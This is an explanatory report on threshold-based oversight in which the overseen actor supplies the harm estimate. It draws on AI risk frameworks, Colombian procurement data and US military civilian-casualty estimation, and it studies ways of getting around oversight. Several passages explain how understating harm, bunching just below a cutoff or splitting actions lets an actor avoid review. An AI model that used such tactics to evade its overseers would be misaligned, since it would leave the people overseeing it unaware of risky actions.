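# Biased self-reported harm estimates in threshold-based AI oversight

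## How a harm threshold works when the actor supplies the estimate

A harm threshold is a level of expected harm at which a decision must go to a higher authority or meet stricter rules. Armed forces, bank regulators, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) and people who deploy AI agents all use thresholds of roughly this kind. AI agents are AI systems that take actions with tools, such as editing code or sending email, with little step-by-step direction. In many of these schemes, the actor under oversight also supplies the harm estimate that determines whether any oversight happens. If that estimate is wrongly below the threshold, no review takes place, and nobody higher up learns that one was needed.

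Suppose a plant manager wants to make a repair without shutting the plant down. Company rules let her decide alone if she expects less than $10 million of damage. Otherwise she needs head office's consent. She estimates a 2% chance of a leak and $300 million of damage if one occurs, so the expected damage is $6 million and she goes ahead. If she had estimated a 4% chance, the expected damage would have been $12 million and head office would have decided.

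Her $6 million is an expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. It is also a prior estimate, the harm an actor expects before acting, and she compares it with the threshold. Escalation means passing the decision to someone with more authority before acting. The after-the-fact count is the damage recorded once the repair is over. Here that count will be either zero or about $300 million, so it won't match her $6 million even if her estimate was good.

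Harm thresholds use different units. The US military has set one in expected civilian deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives other examples. US aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Crossing a threshold can trigger oversight without stopping the activity. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could hold a veto. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the chipmaker NVIDIA's existing framework, under which a model with a risk score of 4 needs a business unit leader's approval and a model with a score of 5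 needs an independent committee's.

Most AI developers use capability thresholds rather than limits on expected harm, because nobody can yet reliably estimate the expected harm from their models. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that such thresholds use ability as a proxy for risk and often leave out context, such as who might want to misuse the model. The developer usually runs the tests and interprets the results, so it is in the same position as the plant manager.

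Thresholds exist because review takes resources. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives a rule for AI agents that an action is worth reviewing only if the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed exceeds the cost of reviewing it, provided that errors do not spread from one action to the next. Applying this rule requires an estimate of the harm, and the actor is usually the easiest source.

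Estimates are calibrated if they match what happens over the long run. About 20% of events given a 20% chance should occur, and repairs estimated in advance to cause $6 million of damage each should cause about that much on average. Understatement means that estimates or counts are systematically below the true figures, whether or not anyone intends it.

### What a low estimate does to the threshold

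Let h be the true expected harm of an action and T the threshold. Suppose the actor reports r × h, with r below 1. The actor escalates when r × h is at least T, or equivalently when h is at least T/r. Reporting a tenth of the true figure therefore has the same effect as multiplying the threshold by ten.

How much this matters depends on how harm varies across actions. This hypothetical example assumes that the expected harms of a large set of actions follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve. Most actions then carry little harm and a few carry a great deal. The median is 1, the standard deviation of the logarithm is 2, and the threshold T is 10. The few very harmful actions raise the mean to about 7.4.

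| Reported share of true harm (r) | True harm at which escalation starts | Actions escalated | Share of total expected harm under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12.5% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6.7% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 40 | 3.3% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.1% | 38% |

The third column is 1 − Φ(ln(T/r)/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The last column comes from the Lorenz curve, which gives the share of a total that belongs to the lowest fraction p of cases. For lognormal harms, that share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of harm (*Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data*, 2019). When reports are honest, the 87.5% of actions below the threshold account for about 20% of the expected harm, and reviewers see the actions that account for the other 80%.

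Out of 1,000 actions, 125 should go to a higher authority, but only 11 do when r is 0.1. The other 114 have an average expected harm of about 27, nearly three times the threshold. Review still covers 38% of the harm, because the estimates for the worst actions exceed T even at a tenth of their true value. The missed actions are serious but not extreme, with expected harms between 10 and 100.

Moderate errors can multiply into a tenfold understatement of harm. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. An analyst who puts each of the three at half its true value reports an eighth of the harm. The paper also calculates the chance of success as a product of probabilities for the successive stages of an attack,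 so each added stage is another place where a small underestimate can reduce the total.

### Four sources of error

An actor can honestly underestimate harm, because people tend to judge their own plans too favourably. The best-documented cases come from public works, where the harm is an overspend. In *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) reviewed the risk estimates for a tram line whose cost eventually overran by 52% in real terms. The project team had said it was more than 95% certain of staying within its budget, but other data available to the planners suggested a 20% chance of exceeding it, so the team had understated the risk at least fourfold. Flyvbjerg and Budzier attribute this largely to optimism bias, which they treat as a form of self-deception, and to the habit of basing estimates on the details of the current plan instead of the record of similar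 plans.

An actor can reason well and still lack the facts it needs to estimate harm. Koessler and colleagues observe that AI companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence about hostile groups and weak points in society. Neither has all the information needed to estimate the risk. Missing evidence also tends to lower the estimate, because a hazard that nobody has found usually counts as zero. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model's risks may still be high when testers find none, particularly if the testers had little time or access.

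An estimate can be calculated correctly and still be too low because the rule or the actor defines harm too narrowly. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a threshold that counts only harm within 12 months, which would suit a company's yearly planning but could exclude harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The choice of baseline can also leave out harm. Many AI developers assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, and Ziosi and colleagues note that they measure it against different and moving baselines, including competitors' models. If the baseline rises with each release, five releases that each add 9 units of harm all pass under a threshold of 10, though together they add 45.

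Estimates of harm can differ greatly depending on how harm is defined. Anterola and colleagues compare two figures for cybercrime. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, while worldwide damage is estimated at roughly $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The second figure is about 30 times the first, but it covers the whole world and includes spending on defence against attacks. Anterola and colleagues treat the reported losses as a lower bound and conclude that a threshold based on them alone would substantially understate the harm.

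An actor who knows the threshold and wants to avoid review has a reason to report a harm estimate just under it. Koessler and colleagues list this among the main arguments against risk thresholds for AI. They say estimates of AI risk are so uncertain and subjective that a company could produce the result it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility". It is hard to test whether AI companies do this because they publish few numerical estimates. Government purchasing offers a much better test, because officials must estimate a purchase's value in advance, and a larger estimate brings a slower and more competitive procedure.

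Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, examined Colombian procurement records from 2011 to 2026. In the last 5% of values below the cutoff for small purchases, they found 49,631 more purchases than a smooth distribution would place there, or 86% of all purchases in that range. Below the higher cutoff, above which an open tender is the default, the excess was 3,157, or 63%. Round numbers cannot explain much of this, because the cutoffs depend on each buyer's budget and move every January with the minimum wage, and the spike moves with them. There was no spike at the previous year's cutoff. Procedures without a value limit show only small spikes at the same points, which suggests that the pull of the cutoff as a familiar number accounts for about a tenth of the effect.

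Bunching of this sort does not prove that every buyer misstated the value. Some may have reduced the purchase itself, which a threshold might reasonably encourage. But 46.2% of the contracts bunched under the tender cutoff ended above it, through additions that Colombian law allows after the award, which casts doubt on smaller purchases as a full explanation. Additions are common in any case. About 49% of the bunched contracts received one, compared with about 39% of ordinary contracts of the same value. The rate for contracts just above the cutoff was 44%, which differs from the bunched contracts' rate by less than the margin of error. The finding that the rule affects estimates is firm, but how many of the low estimates were false is much less certain.

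Telling honest errors from strategic ones is harder still. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) argues that honest forecasters learn from their mistakes, so their errors should shrink over time, and errors that persist for decades suggest that incentives are the cause. It therefore rejects optimism as the main cause of low cost estimates. The argument is good when outcomes are easy to see, as construction costs are. It is weaker when forecasters never get an accurate account of the harm, because honest errors can then persist as long as dishonest ones.

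### Why a lower threshold repairs only some of this

The obvious remedy for low estimates is to lower the threshold. If every actor reports exactly a tenth of the true harm, setting T at 1 instead of 10 restores the original rule, and the 12.5% of actions that should escalate do so. Multiplying every estimate by ten has the same effect. British transport planners do something like this when they raise cost estimates by a standard percentage based on overruns in past projects of the same type.

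The repair works only if r is the same everywhere. Suppose instead that half the actors report the full harm and half report a hundredth of it, so the geometric mean understatement is still tenfold. With T at 1, the accurate half escalates 50% of its actions, most of them minor, while the other half escalates only the 1.1% with a true harm above 100. Reviewers receive 25.5% of all actions, twice the intended load, but those actions account for only 68% of the expected harm, compared with 80% under an unbiased system. To guarantee review of every action with a true harm above 10, the authority would have to set T at 0.1 and review half of all actions.

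The bias probably varies from case to case. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that optimism dominates in small projects that get no attention from top management, while deliberate misrepresentation dominates in large, high-stakes ones. If that pattern holds in other fields, no single correction will suit both small and large cases. Adjusting the correction for each case brings back the original problem of relying on the actor's own claims. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe how planners may argue for a smaller uplift by citing their skill at managing risks, which nobody can test at the planning stage.

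*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human who reviews an AI agent's actions and becomes less reliable as escalations increase. In that model, a lower threshold sends more of the dangerous actions to the reviewer but also makes the reviewer more likely to approve them.

Strategic reporting is harder to correct for, because r then depends on T. An actor who understates only the figures that would otherwise cross the threshold reports 9.9 for a true harm of 9.9 and also for a true harm of 60, and a flat correction cannot separate the two. If actors could understate harm only up to a fixed limit, say tenfold, lowering T by that factor would still work. But nothing guarantees such a limit, and a lower threshold gives an actor more cases worth understating. Actors can also avoid the threshold in other ways, such as splitting one action into several. The Colombian figures provide no evidence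 that low thresholds discourage this behavior. At the small-purchase cutoff, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño measured the strongest bunching among the buyers with the lowest thresholds, more than twice as strong as among those with the highest. These buyers also have the smallest budgets and may differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Estimates before the event and counts after it

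Overseers can check whether estimates run low by comparing them with the outcomes that followed, which regulators call backtesting. The results are hard to interpret because the harm people record after an action can differ from the estimate for reasons unrelated to the estimate's quality.

Chance alone can make a correct estimate look too high. Suppose that the harm from a single action is lognormal, with a standard deviation of 2 for the logarithm, and that the actor's estimate is exactly the true mean. *The infimum values of the probability functions for some infinitely divisible distributions* (2023) gives the probability that the outcome falls below a fraction κ of the mean as Φ(ln κ/σ + σ/2). The outcome is therefore below the estimate 84% of the time, and below a tenth of the estimate 44% of the time. A correct estimate would normally produce a run of low outcomes, but a long run of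 them can also hide an estimate that is far too low until a rare disaster occurs. Averaging over many actions helps slowly, since the standard error of the average harm is still about 73% of the true mean after 100 such actions.

The same caution applies to bad outcomes. The Edinburgh tram's overrun does not show that its planners were wrong to be 95% certain, since a 5% risk comes true one time in twenty. The 20% figure, which they could have consulted before they started, is stronger evidence that they were overconfident.

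The count may also be incomplete. Let c be the share of the true harm that gets recorded, and r the ratio of estimated to true harm. Over many actions, the average count divided by the average prior estimate is c/r, and backtesting reveals only this ratio. If actors predict a tenth of the harm and investigators record a tenth, the ratio is 1 and the estimates look perfectly calibrated. If actors predict the harm correctly but investigators record a tenth of it, the estimates look ten times too high, and a conscientious analyst would lower them.

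A low count after an event does not prove that the estimate before it was low, but the two are linked because people use counts to correct their estimates. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies and regulators gather data on near misses and small-scale harms for this purpose. An actor who keeps adjusting the estimates until they match the record will end up with r equal to c, and will pass every backtest while understating the harm by as much as the record does. An independent count can reveal how much the official record leaves out, but outsiders can learn what the actor expected beforehand only if the actor wrote the estimate down and they can read it.

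## Estimating civilian deaths before a strike: the US cut-off value

US air strikes are among the few activities where outsiders can sometimes learn what an actor expected beforehand. The military has a written method for predicting civilian casualties, and it has released investigations of several strikes that killed people its planners did not know were there. Until 2018, it also compared the prediction with a harm threshold, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV). If the expected number of civilian deaths exceeded the NCV, the strike needed approval from a higher command. Analysts in the operations centres that ran the strikes typically made the predictions.

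### From a target to a number

The military calls its method collateral damage estimation. The Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a manual for all US commands, summarizes it as a few questions. Planners first confirm that the target is what they believe it is (positive identification). They then look for civilians and protected sites, such as schools, hospitals, mosques and dams, within range of the weapon. If they find any, they ask whether a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, would spare them. They estimate casualties and work out who must approve the strike only if neither would.

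Analysts do much of the work by looking up a radius for the weapon, drawing a circle of that size around the target and checking whether anything civilian lies inside. If nothing does, they rate the risk as low and end the assessment. Otherwise they move to the next level, which usually allows a smaller circle but puts more restrictions on the attack.

| Level | Weapon the analysts assume | What sets the radius |
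|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory | 10% chance of a serious wound to a person standing in the open |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons in general | Same as level 1 |
| 3 | The particular warhead and fuse | Same as level 1 |
| 4 | Usually a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target | 1% chance of structural damage to a nearby building |
| 5 | The weapon chosen at level 3 or 4 | Analysts keep the earlier radius and estimate casualties within it |

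The radius allows for inaccuracy as well as blast. Suppose 90% of a bomb's impacts fall within 8 metres of the aimpoint, and planners know the target's position to within 6 metres with 90% confidence. The combined error is √(8² + 6²), or 10 metres, which analysts add to the reach of the explosion. Planners can reduce the danger by delaying the fuse so that the ground or the target's walls absorb fragments, by moving the aimpoint, or by choosing the direction of attack, since most fragments fly forward.

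At level 5 the analysts calculate a figure for each building or outdoor site that the weapon could affect:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for buildings within the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half reaches. Analysts take the number of people from a regional table of building types, with separate values for day and night, unless they have better intelligence about the site. They add up the results and round up to a whole number.

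A hypothetical house near a target has 1,200 square feet of floor space in the outer half of the radius. If the table assumes 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 6 by night, the formula gives 0.6 casualties by day and 1.8 by night, which round up to 1 and 2. With an NCV of 1, the strike would count as low-risk by day. If refugees had crowded into the house, so that it held 60 people per 1,000 square feet, the same formula would give 18 casualties, but analysts who had not seen them arrive would still report 1.

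The Joint Staff rounds the radii upwards and bases the table on maximum densities for each activity, which raises the estimates. Most of the omissions lower them. Analysts do not count unknown passers-by or cars, and they leave out secondary explosions, such as those from a hidden weapons store, because nobody can predict them consistently. They count people inside the target itself if it has a known civilian use or if intelligence indicates human shields, but they do not count civilians in a building they believe to be purely military.

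Strikes that pass at any of the first four levels usually receive no casualty figure. When time is short, aircrew or a controller on the ground can make a verbal "field" estimate, which the manual describes as a degraded form of the method with a higher risk of error.

### Who could approve a strike

If the casualty estimate was at or below the NCV for at least one time of day, planners could rate the strike as low-risk and restrict it to that time. If every estimate was above the NCV, the strike needed approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated that power. A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News (*This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*) that the number was "a way of deciding who can approve the attack". The law of war still required a separate judgement that the expected harm to civilians was not excessive compared with the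 military gain. Strictly, the formula estimates casualties, which can include the wounded, though officers and reporters usually describe the NCV as a number of deaths.

The threshold was created partly so that commanders would not have to argue over each strike. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS), described its origins to the trade publication Defense Daily. On 7 October 2001, a drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because four people near him might have been civilians. Some months later, US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for operations in the region, held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that a commander whose target had four bystanders nearby could proceed if the limit was six.

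The US cut-off in Iraq in 2003 was 30 expected civilian deaths. Accounts of the cut-off in Afghanistan around 2010 disagree. McNeal, a law professor, reports in *Guest Post*, a summary of his research on US targeting, that even one expected civilian casualty in a pre-planned strike required the defence secretary's approval. A former officer told Military Times that the cut-off was nine. Both could be right, since commanders used different values for different targets and times.

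Against ISIS, the cut-off value was at first zero for most targets. Military Times reported in 2016 that, since the previous autumn, the Pentagon had let the campaign's commander, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, approve strikes that had previously gone to CENTCOM. The riskiest strikes still went to the White House. Six defence officials described a sliding scale that depended on the target's value and location and permitted up to 10 civilian casualties in several areas. These areas could be as small as a city block, and the permission could last only hours.

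Escalation did not necessarily lead to a stricter decision. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of CENTCOM, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilian deaths. He said that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. This is one officer's recollection, and he may have asked only when the case was strong, while having to wake a general may have discouraged weaker requests. But if his account is typical, the threshold's effect came mostly from the planning it required of subordinates, and very little from the superior's review.

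### Hatra, 13 March 2015

The attack on an ISIS checkpoint near Hatra, in northern Iraq, took place under the strictest possible threshold. BuzzFeed News found the standard "NCV = 0" in the military's declassified investigation, which means the decision should have gone to a higher command if the estimate was even one civilian casualty.

Two cars stopped at the checkpoint before the aircraft attacked. According to CENTCOM's *Executive Summary of Allegations of Civilian Casualties* (2015), the drivers got out and interacted with the guards for about 40 minutes, while other vehicles drove on after a brief stop. The aircrew reported this to the air operations centre, and the crew and staff there concluded that the drivers and cars belonged to ISIS. The centre authorised a strike on them as well as the checkpoint. Planners therefore expected to kill no civilians. Video later showed four more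 people leaving the cars after the crew released its weapons, just before impact. The investigating officer concluded that they were probably civilians, because nobody had identified them as fighters and a car owner had reported civilian deaths.

Emails released with CAOC (2016), the air operations centre's later review, show that the military's first record of the strike listed four enemy dead, a guard shack and two vehicles. CENTCOM learned of the civilians only because the owner of one car wrote to ask for compensation. She said her car had carried a driver, two women and three children, and the other a family. Woods (2015), writing for the monitoring group Airwars, used her letter to put the toll at seven or more, compared with CENTCOM's four. The Washington Post later reported eleven deaths. The CAOC review concluded that this figure might be accurate but that the available evidence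 could neither prove nor disprove it. Airwars' entry for the strike, *CI051*, goes further and states that the US-led coalition raised its own estimate to eleven.

The planners mistook the drivers at the checkpoint for ISIS members because of how long they stayed, and did not know about the passengers. Sisk (2016), in *A-10 Pilot Justified in Airstrike That Killed Four Civilians*, reports a military spokesman's statement that the strike would not have gone ahead if the planners had known of civilians in the car. The spokesman added that the pilot could not see inside it at any point. The official finding that the crew had no chance to detect the passengers applies most clearly to the first attack. In footage of the ten seconds before a later pass with the aircraft's gun, CAOC reviewers counted five people near the cars, though unlike the crew, they had time to study the footage.

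A lower threshold can catch some low estimates, but not an estimate of zero. The NCV could not go below zero, so no stricter value would have stopped this strike.

### Al-Jadidah, 17 March 2017

Two years later, Iraqi troops advancing into the al-Jadidah district of Mosul came under fire from two ISIS snipers on the second floor of a building. A coalition command post in Erbil approved an air strike on the snipers, one of 81 attacks in support of the Iraqi force that day. The official account is *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017). The commander did not know of any civilians in the building. He chose a 500-pound-class guided bomb with a delayed fuse and expected its effects to stay on the second floor. Later engineering analysis suggested that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16–20% of the structure.

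The building collapsed, killing 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors and four more next door. Witnesses and media reported another 36 people who may have been there, but investigators could not determine what happened to them. Airwars compiled local reports of 230 to 520 deaths, which the military logged in its *CIVCAS Cell Initial Assessment* (2022).

The planners were badly wrong about how many people were in the building, though their mistake was understandable. Surveillance had shown ISIS forcing families out of their homes, so the district looked empty. But a well-known neighbour had invited those families into his house, so the evictions that made the area seem safer to bomb had also filled this building. Neither Iraqi observers nor coalition aircraft saw the people go in. Bad weather had also prevented video monitoring for two days before the strike, according to a separate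 Defense Daily article based on the released investigation files. The files conflict on whether planners had been warned of high civilian risk.

Planners also missed the explosives. Isler concluded that ISIS had hidden a store in the building with more than four times the explosive content of the bomb, and that the bomb set it off. Following the manual perfectly would not have caught this, because analysts leave out secondary explosions. Isler found that the commander could not have predicted them. However, Sarah Holewinski Yager, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told The Intercept (2022) that planners can know explosives are present and roughly how large a blast they might cause. She was discussing a 2015 strike on an ISIS bomb factory in Hawija, where explosives were more predictable than in the Mosul house because of the target's purpose.

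The error about occupancy matters more for the decision than the error about explosives. The explosives caused most of the deaths, but Isler found that the commander would not have approved the attack if he had known how many people were inside.

There may have been no casualty estimate to compare with a threshold. The commander, Brigadier General John Richardson, told investigators that planners had not made even an informal damage estimate just before the strike. The snipers were within 65 metres of Iraqi troops, and earlier surveillance had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be there. John Emery, a scholar who has written about such estimates, told Defense Daily that skipping one here was negligent and that the harm was foreseeable. The situation was urgent, but the decision to skip the estimate relied on the belief that civilians were unlikely to be there, which the estimate should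 have tested.

### Whether anyone checked the estimates

Two cases are too few to show how far US estimates run low on average. That would require comparing predicted and actual casualties across many strikes, which critics say the military never did. Larry Lewis, a researcher who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, recommended such a comparison then and again in a 2018 study. The 2018 study, quoted in Defense Daily, found that the estimation process had "never been calibrated with real world data". It acknowledged that estimates could be too high as well as too low, and that correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom. But Lewis described a systematic problem in which strikes on buildings caused civilian casualties that planners had not anticipated.

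Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official, made a similar complaint to Defense Daily. He said the military had stopped on-the-ground investigations of strikes in 2015, so nobody compared anticipated deaths with actual ones. When he worked on targets in Iraq in 2003, his team took population figures from old censuses.

The Pentagon replied that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. A spokesman added that it was generally impractical to measure how well a particular software tool reduces casualties, because many other things, including the enemy's actions, affect the outcome. This is a reasonable point about measuring how many lives a tool saves, which requires knowing what would have happened without it. But checking the tool's calibration only requires comparing its predictions with a reliable count of the dead, though such a count is difficult to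 get.

Defenders of the process argue that critics concentrate on the failures. In an article for Just Security, several writers who have served in military operations describe precautions that prevent harm before anyone calculates a casualty figure, including no-strike lists, smaller weapons and drones that watch for passers-by. They also point out that a commander's legal responsibility depends on what he knew or should have known, not on the eventual number of casualties. The Joint Staff warned commanders never to treat the estimate as a precise casualty count.

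That warning is fair for any single strike, but the military used the number to decide who could approve an attack, so it matters whether the estimates are right on average. There is some reason to expect them to be low, because they omit unseen passers-by and secondary explosions, which can only add deaths. The generous assumptions about radius and occupancy may offset this in ordinary cases, but nobody can say by how much without the comparison that Lewis proposed.

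McNeal offers the best numerical evidence for the defence. Among pre-planned CENTCOM operations that followed the method, fewer than 1% caused civilian casualties. Of those incidents, 70% happened because forces failed to identify the target and 22% because a weapon malfunctioned. A commander had knowingly accepted civilian harm in exchange for the military gain in only 8%.

These figures suggest that the method works well when planners have time and correct information, and that the NCV had little to do with most of the harm. The casualty formula assumes a correctly identified target and a working weapon, so it does not cover the cause of harm in 92% of the incidents. The figures cover only the incidents the military knew about, and they exclude strikes planned at short notice. Such strikes were the vast majority in Iraq and Syria, according to Military Times, and they included Hatra and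 al-Jadidah.

A restriction that does not depend on a casualty estimate may work better in such conditions. In Afghanistan, a special operations command noticed that air support for troops caused more civilian casualties when the target was a residential compound. Its commander limited air attacks on compounds, and McNeal reports that the number of incidents fell dramatically, though other changes may have contributed. A pilot can recognise a compound without knowing who is inside, so a mistaken count of zero civilians is much less likely to make this rule fail.

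### After the cut-off value

The Pentagon removed the NCV from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found the values "to be either effective or useful". Critics of the estimates were divided. Garlasco thought the NCV had served little purpose, since nobody could trust the figure that planners compared with it. Chris Woods of Airwars thought untested estimates were a reason to keep a limit. He said that civilian harm falls when commanders are told clearly that only one or five deaths are acceptable. This is plausible, but the article gives no figures for it, and low limits may also be more common on easier battlefields. Yager valued the NCV because it forced a conversation about civilians before a campaign.

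After the term was removed, the authority to approve a strike still depended on the level of civilian casualties tolerated under each operation's rules of engagement, according to Just Security. The Pentagon also began a wider programme to reduce civilian harm in 2022, and Myers (2023) reports in *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* that department-wide orders followed in December 2023. The programme called for mapping civilians' locations in real time and analysing the risks more deeply before an attack, which might have helped at al-Jadidah.

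The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. It also lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force, according to more than a dozen current and former national security staff cited in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the cuts against the advice of senior officers, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026). By August 2026 a partial restoration seemed possible. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) found that the Pentagon had meanwhile scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work of its reduced civilian-protection staff.

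If the US military still uses a fixed number of expected civilian deaths to decide when a strike needs a higher commander's approval, that number is not public. The military traditionally kept its cut-off values (NCVs) secret, and the edition of the manual that dropped them is classified.

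## Counting civilian deaths after strikes: Iraq and Syria

The US-led coalition has acknowledged far fewer civilian deaths in its war against ISIS than outside investigators have counted. Wilke, in *Voice, Hierarchies of Credibility, and Civilian Harm in US Military Assessments*, gives the coalition's official count as 1,457 and Airwars' independent count as 8,263 to 13,359. Airwars' running tally, on its page *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*, has since changed slightly, to between 8,264 and 13,360 deaths, with 1,475 acknowledged by the coalition.

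On the newer figures, the official count is 11% to 18% of the independent count. If Airwars is right, military planners could underestimate deaths by a factor of 5.5 to 9 and their estimates would still match the official record exactly.

Most of the gap comes from incidents the coalition does not acknowledge at all. It acknowledges 368 incidents, averaging 4 deaths each, while Airwars lists 1,561, averaging 5 to 9. Doubling the toll of every acknowledged incident would raise the official count to only about 2,950.

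### How each side counts

The coalition may learn of a possible incident from its own staff, such as a pilot who notices civilians near a target, or from outsiders. Officers in a casualty cell then look for a matching strike in the coalition's logs. If they find one, they usually write a credibility assessment using the logs, chat messages and aircraft video. They judge the report credible if it is "more likely than not" that the strike killed or injured civilians, which officials interpret as a 51% probability. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) describes this process. Congress required the review, and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, led it.

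The standard of proof can change the count even when everyone agrees that a strike took place. Airwars reports that the coalition accepted that three British strikes caused civilian casualties, though the UK insists they harmed no civilians. The UK has not explained its standard, but outsiders believe it is close to the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt".

Airwars works in the opposite direction, starting with local news, social media posts and reports by other organisations. Its researchers then assess whether the coalition was responsible and grade each incident. The definitions below come from an archived edition of Airwars' tally, *US-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*, and the figures come from the current edition.

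| Grade | Meaning | Incidents | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | The attacker accepts responsibility, or at least two credible sources report the harm and the attacker was likely or known to be active nearby | 1,561 | 8,264–13,360 |
| Weak | A single source | 435 | 2,397–2,821 |
| Contested | Competing claims about who was responsible | 784 | 7,879–12,584 |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, or someone else was probably responsible | 229 | 693–1,076 |

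Airwars includes only the top row in its main estimate. That row contains less than half of the 19,233 to 29,841 deaths that local sources have attributed to the coalition.

### A ground survey of 103 strikes

Neither method starts with a full list of strikes and counts how many killed civilians. Khan and Gopal (2017) did this in *The Uncounted* for three parts of Nineveh province in northern Iraq. The two journalists chose places of different sizes that ISIS had recently lost: the centre of Shura, a small town; the centre of Qaiyara, a larger one; and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood in eastern Mosul. They tried to find every air strike in each place from the period of ISIS control, including those that had killed only fighters or nobody, and found 103 in total.

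The investigators explained their fieldwork in an Airwars interview, *Counting the Uncounted* (2017). They searched street by street and compared satellite images from before and after the fighting to avoid missing destroyed buildings. They excluded houses that residents had demolished in revenge against ISIS members, and damage from artillery and close ground combat. At each site they interviewed witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS use, such as weapons or literature. They also checked each reported death with health officials, security forces or local administrators.

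The Iraqi air force had bombed the same areas, so the journalists gave the coordinates of the strikes to coalition analysts in Qatar. The analysts classed a strike as "probable" if the coalition had logged one within 50 metres and as "unlikely" otherwise.

| Strikes included | Number | Killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 m of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | At least 21 |
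| Within 600 m of a logged coalition strike | 65 | 15 | At least 54 |
| All air strikes, including Iraqi ones | 103 | About one in five | 75 |

The journalists found that about one strike in five killed a civilian, whichever group of strikes they used. That was 31 times the rate in the coalition's own data, by which 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157, had killed a civilian.

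Thirty strikes is a small sample. A standard 95% interval for 6 out of 30 runs from about 10% to 37%, though even 10% is 15 times the official rate. The real uncertainty is larger because the strikes were clustered in three places. In Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed civilians, so the rate in the other two areas combined must have been much lower, roughly one in eight.

The official rate also covers all of Iraq, and these three areas may have been unusual. The journalists argue that their sample was probably conservative. It left out western Mosul, where the war may have killed the most civilians, and all strikes after December 2016, when the US let more ground commanders call them in. The coalition also had better informants in this region than in some others. But all three places were built up, and strikes on open country probably killed fewer people. A search for wrecked buildings could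 also miss harmless strikes on roads or fields.

Extrapolating from the sample suggests that it was not typical. The 30 matched strikes killed an average of 0.7 civilians each. At that rate, 14,000 strikes would have killed about 9,800 people in Iraq. Airwars estimated at most 3,000 deaths there, and the coalition estimated 466. Airwars certainly missed some deaths. Its director told Khan and Gopal that it might be "significantly underreporting" in Iraq because local news coverage was weak, and Khan could confidently match only two or so of the Qaiyara incidents to Airwars' records. But Airwars would have had to miss more than two-thirds of all deaths for the true total to reach 9,800. The coalition's total also includes deaths from artillery attacks, which the journalists excluded, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

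The safest comparison is between official and independent counts of deaths from the same strikes. When Khan and Gopal published, the coalition had acknowledged none of the 21 deaths from the strikes that its own analysts matched to the log. This is strong evidence that the official count was far too low in these areas, but it does not justify applying the multiple of 31 to the whole campaign.

### What the military's own files contain

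Khan later obtained many of the military's credibility assessments through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analysed 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments from September 2014 to January 2018. Officers had judged 216 (16%) of the reports credible.

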